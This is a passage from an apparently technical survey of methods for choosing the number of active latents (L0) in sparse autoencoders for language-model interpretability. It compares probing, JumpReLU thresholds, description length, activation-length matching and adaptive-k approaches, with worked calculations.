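At an L0 of 10 or 2,000, the values were widely spread around zero, which suggests heavy mixing. They were much closer to zero at 200. At 750, most were closer still, but a large group was above 10. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that some latents had become cleaner and others more mixed, so that 750 was too low for some and too high for others.

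BatchTopK applies one threshold to every latent after training, so it could plausibly activate the right total number of latents but on the wrong inputs. If a weak feature needs a threshold of 1 and a strong one needs a threshold of 5, a shared threshold of 3 misses the weak feature and may let the strong feature's latent fire on interference.

### Whether the probing peak marks the true L0

The measure c uses only an SAE's decoder, while probing uses the coefficients from its encoder. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* points out that a latent can have the right direction but almost never fire because TopK selects other latents instead. Probing could detect this fault, which c would miss. But probing can miss a faulty decoder. In Chanin's audit, probing accuracy stayed high after he scrambled one. A low L0 that harms both the encoder and the decoder is therefore probably too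 low.

It's less clear that the best L0 for probing is the true L0. Probing measures how useful the latents are for detecting concepts that people have labelled. Raising L0 trades precision for recall, and the best compromise may depend on the concepts and the classifier. The scores can also differ little between values of L0. On layer 12 of Gemma, F1 ranged only from roughly 0.78 to 0.84, which makes neighbouring values of L0 hard to tell apart.

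Probing results also depend on the encoder's design. *Size Doesn't Matter* (2026) changed how the encoder scores latents on the language model Qwen3-8B, replacing the dot product with the activation with a score based on cosine similarity. At the same L0, reconstruction was equally good, but probing with a single latent improved by about 8 to 11% for values of k between 10 and 160. A better encoder might therefore move the peak even if the language model stays the same.

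The choice of tasks matters too. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves that two codes can have the same reconstruction error and the same L0 while each preserves some property of the activations better than the other does. Which code a researcher would prefer therefore depends on the property they are interested in. Averaging over more than 100 tasks makes the result depend less on any one task, but the average still reflects the concepts people chose to label.

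Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on synthetic data from *SynthSAEBench*. The SAEs recovered features better when their L0 was about three times the true value than when it was 40% below it, so how well an SAE recovers features is only a loose guide to how many are active.

The result of about 200 also comes from dictionaries of only one size. As in the toy models, the best L0 could be too low either because the dictionary has too few latents or because it uses some of them for combinations of features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied dictionary size only on toy data, so nobody knows how far the bend would move with dictionary size in Gemma.

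If the true L0 is nevertheless close to 200, and features have equal strengths and random directions in 2,304 dimensions, the typical interference on an inactive direction would be √(200/2,304), or about 0.29 times a feature's strength. This is between the values for the two large synthetic tests, about 0.21 for *SynthSAEBench* and 0.45 for *Sanity Checks*. Neither test would be far from a language model in its level of interference.

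### Why JumpReLU SAEs settle near the true L0 in toy data

Most of these searches require training many SAEs, each with a different L0. Results with JumpReLU SAEs suggested that fewer might be enough. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained them on the 50-feature toy data with different sparsity penalties λ, L0 stayed close to the true value of 11 over a wide range of λ. They credit a training method from Anthropic that adjusts each latent's threshold together with the rest of the SAE.

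A calculation (not in the paper) shows why the best solution should behave this way. Suppose the dictionary is correct, the features are perpendicular and have strength s, and each active latent adds a penalty of about λ to the loss. Switching off a latent whose feature is active lowers the penalty by λ but raises the error by s², so the loss increases as long as λ is below s². Switching on an additional latent adds λ to the loss and can't lower the error, which is already zero. The best number of active latents therefore equals the number of active features for any λ between 0 and s². With s = 1, λ could rise from 0.01 to 0.9 without changing the count.

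This depends on a gap in strength between the features and everything else. If strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, every feature weaker than √λ disappears. The loss then removes 10% of active features at λ = 0.01, 20% at λ = 0.04 and 50% at λ = 0.25, so L0 falls steadily as λ rises, without levelling off. Noise would make the low end of the λ range less clear, because extra latents there could reduce the error by fitting the noise.

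A plateau in a language model would be evidence of a gap in strength between the latents the SAE keeps and those it drops. It would not prove that the kept latents match features, or that the dropped ones contain no features. If a model had 50 strong features and 150 much weaker ones active, L0 might settle at 50. The absence of a plateau would be just as ambiguous, because a network could have perfectly sparse features whose strengths vary continuously. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso do not report a plateau for Gemma.

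Other SAEs can behave differently even on synthetic data. In Plascencia's experiments, SAEs with an L1 penalty had more active latents at the strongest penalty than at weaker ones, while the coefficients shrank.

JumpReLU SAEs did have an advantage on Gemma at high L0. Their decoder similarity rose much less than that of BatchTopK SAEs, and they were much better at probing. Their thresholds also varied more between latents as L0 rose. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso think that separate thresholds let each latent stay near its own best value, but they did not test this, for example by forcing all the latents to share one threshold. Because of this advantage, JumpReLU SAEs are less sensitive to a wrong L0, which is useful in practice but flattens the curve a researcher would use to find the right one.

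### Choosing by description length

Ayonrinde and colleagues use description length to choose L0 and dictionary size together. They fix an acceptable reconstruction error and look for the SAE with the shortest description length that achieves it. This assumes that the features a network really uses also give the shortest description.

They tested the method on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits, by comparing SAEs with the same error:

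- Small dictionaries with a high L0 learned small fragments of digits. Their codes were long because they had to send many coefficients.
- Very large dictionaries with a low L0 learned nearly whole digits. Their codes were long because naming one latent among so many takes more bits.
- The shortest code came from an SAE between these extremes, whose latents resembled pen strokes.

Strokes are a sensible way to describe handwriting, but MNIST has no list of true features, so this is a judgement about which latents look meaningful.

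The Gemma sweep shows why the method can't select L0 for a dictionary of fixed size. With 32,768 latents and 7 bits per coefficient, each active latent takes 22 bits, 15 of them to identify the latent. An L0 of 100 therefore requires 2,200 bits per token, and an L0 of 200 requires 4,400. The higher L0 gives lower error, but whether that justifies the extra 2,200 bits depends largely on how much error a researcher will accept. Researchers could also vary the dictionary size, but that would require many more training runs.

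Correlated features cause a second problem, because adding a latent for a frequent combination can shorten the code. Suppose two on-off features are each active on 10% of inputs. If they are independent, a code with separate latents needs 0.938 bits per input, and adding a third latent for the combination raises this to 0.954. Once the correlation exceeds about 0.16, the code with three latents is shorter. At a correlation of 0.4, it needs 0.875 bits. A count based on the shortest code would then record one active feature when both are active.

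### Matching the length of the activation

Another way to choose L0 is to use the length of the activation. If features are perpendicular, the squared length of an activation equals the sum of their squared strengths. Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025) use this relation in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*. Their encoder ranks the latents by the size of their contributions and adds them until the length of the code is as close as possible to that of the centred activation. Perpendicular features of strengths 2, 1 and 1 give a squared length of 6. The sum of the squared coefficients is 4 after one latent, 5 after two and 6 after three, so the rule correctly stops at three.

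The method sets the number of active latents separately for each input and does not need a target L0. But the "Canada" activation, which has features of the same three strengths, has a squared length of 9 because its feature directions overlap. Even if the code estimated all three strengths perfectly, its squared length would be less than 9, and the rule would allow more latents if the encoder produced any.

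Random overlaps matter much less when many features are active, because positive and negative ones largely cancel. For 200 features of strength 1 with random directions in 2,304 dimensions, they change the squared length by only about 3%. A small systematic overlap does not cancel. If the active features had an average cosine similarity of just 0.01, the 39,800 ordered pairs would add 398 to the squared length of 200. The length would then suggest about 600 active features. Noise would also raise the estimate, because it makes the activation longer without adding features. (These calculations assume that the encoder estimates the strengths correctly.)

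Such effects might explain Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's observation about these SAEs, whose L0 seems much higher than researchers usually consider practical. They also note that the training loss has an additional setting that may affect L0, so the method still leaves some choice to the researcher.

### Setting L0 during training

Since computing c doesn't require labels, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried to minimise it while training a single SAE. Their procedure starts with L0 too high, changes it slightly every 100 steps and uses the resulting change in c to determine the next adjustment. They added a small bias to move L0 down through the flat part of the curve. Starting high matters because SAEs that began with too low an L0 did not fully recover in the toy experiments.

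The procedure worked very well on toy data but needed a lot of tuning on language models. The dictionary takes many steps to adjust to a new L0, so the procedure can easily overshoot, and random variation in c can hide a shallow slope. The result also depends on the starting L0 and on how quickly L0 is allowed to change.

The forum post *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* describes a way to recover features without finding the true L0. The method trains one SAE on the sum of two reconstruction losses, one with too low an L0 and one with too high an L0. On toy data with 20 features and a true L0 of about 5, the SAE recovered all the features when the two losses were suitably weighted. The higher L0 reduces the incentive to mix correlated features, while the lower one helps rule out unnecessary codes. However, the loss weights had to be tuned against known features, which nobody has for a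 language model.

Several other automatic methods only reach an L0 that the researcher has already chosen. *SynthSAEBench* uses a controller that raises the sparsity penalty when too many latents are active and lowers it when too few are. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) uses a similar controller, but its target is for the sum of the coefficients. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (2026) adds sparsity penalties to TopK SAEs and sets their strength according to how consistently each latent responds to one concept, but the researcher still chooses k.

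### Choosing a different number for each input

A sentence with many ideas may need more latents than a comma does. *AdaptiveK* (2025) uses a linear probe to estimate the complexity of each input and converts that score into a value of k. The researcher chooses the smallest and largest k, so the scores determine which inputs get more latents, but not how many latents correspond to a given score.

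*SoftSAE* (Stępień, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small network together with the SAE to predict k for each input. The loss increases if the average prediction exceeds a budget the researcher sets. Without this budget, the network could keep lowering the error by activating more latents. On layer 12 of Gemma, budgets of 20, 40 and 80 led to average L0 values of 18, 37 and 74, with explained variance of 82.1%, 84.6% and 87.4%. The average L0 therefore follows the budget and provides no evidence about the true L0.

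The differences between inputs may be more informative. In experiments on images, the network assigned more latents to scenes with text or several objects than to a single bird against a plain background. When Stępień and colleagues hid or simplified parts of complex images, the predicted number of latents fell. Black rectangles lowered it less than gradual blurring did, perhaps because their sharp edges looked like additional content. The predictions track visual complexity, but these tests don't establish the researchers' claim that SoftSAE selects the right number of features, since nobody knows the right number for these images.

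Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention*, remove the preset k. Their SAE scores every latent, subtracts a common threshold and sets negative results to zero. It chooses the threshold for each input so that the remaining coefficients add up to 1. Scores of 1, 0.8 and 0.1 give a threshold of 0.4 and two active latents. Halving these scores would make all three latents active, and multiplying the original scores by ten would leave only one active. The number of active latents depends on the scale of the scores, which the SAE learns from the reconstruction loss alone.

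On ImageNet, a large image collection, an average of 24 latents were active. Wang and colleagues then retrained TopK and BatchTopK SAEs with k = 24 and compared them with SAEs using the usual k = 32 on a test dataset of food photographs. BatchTopK improved slightly on all five measures, while TopK improved on three and got worse on two. Wang and colleagues conclude that their method can estimate the level of sparsity. With only two values of k and one test dataset, the comparison suggests that 24 is a useful setting for these SAEs, but doesn't show that it is the best one or that a typical image has 24 active features.
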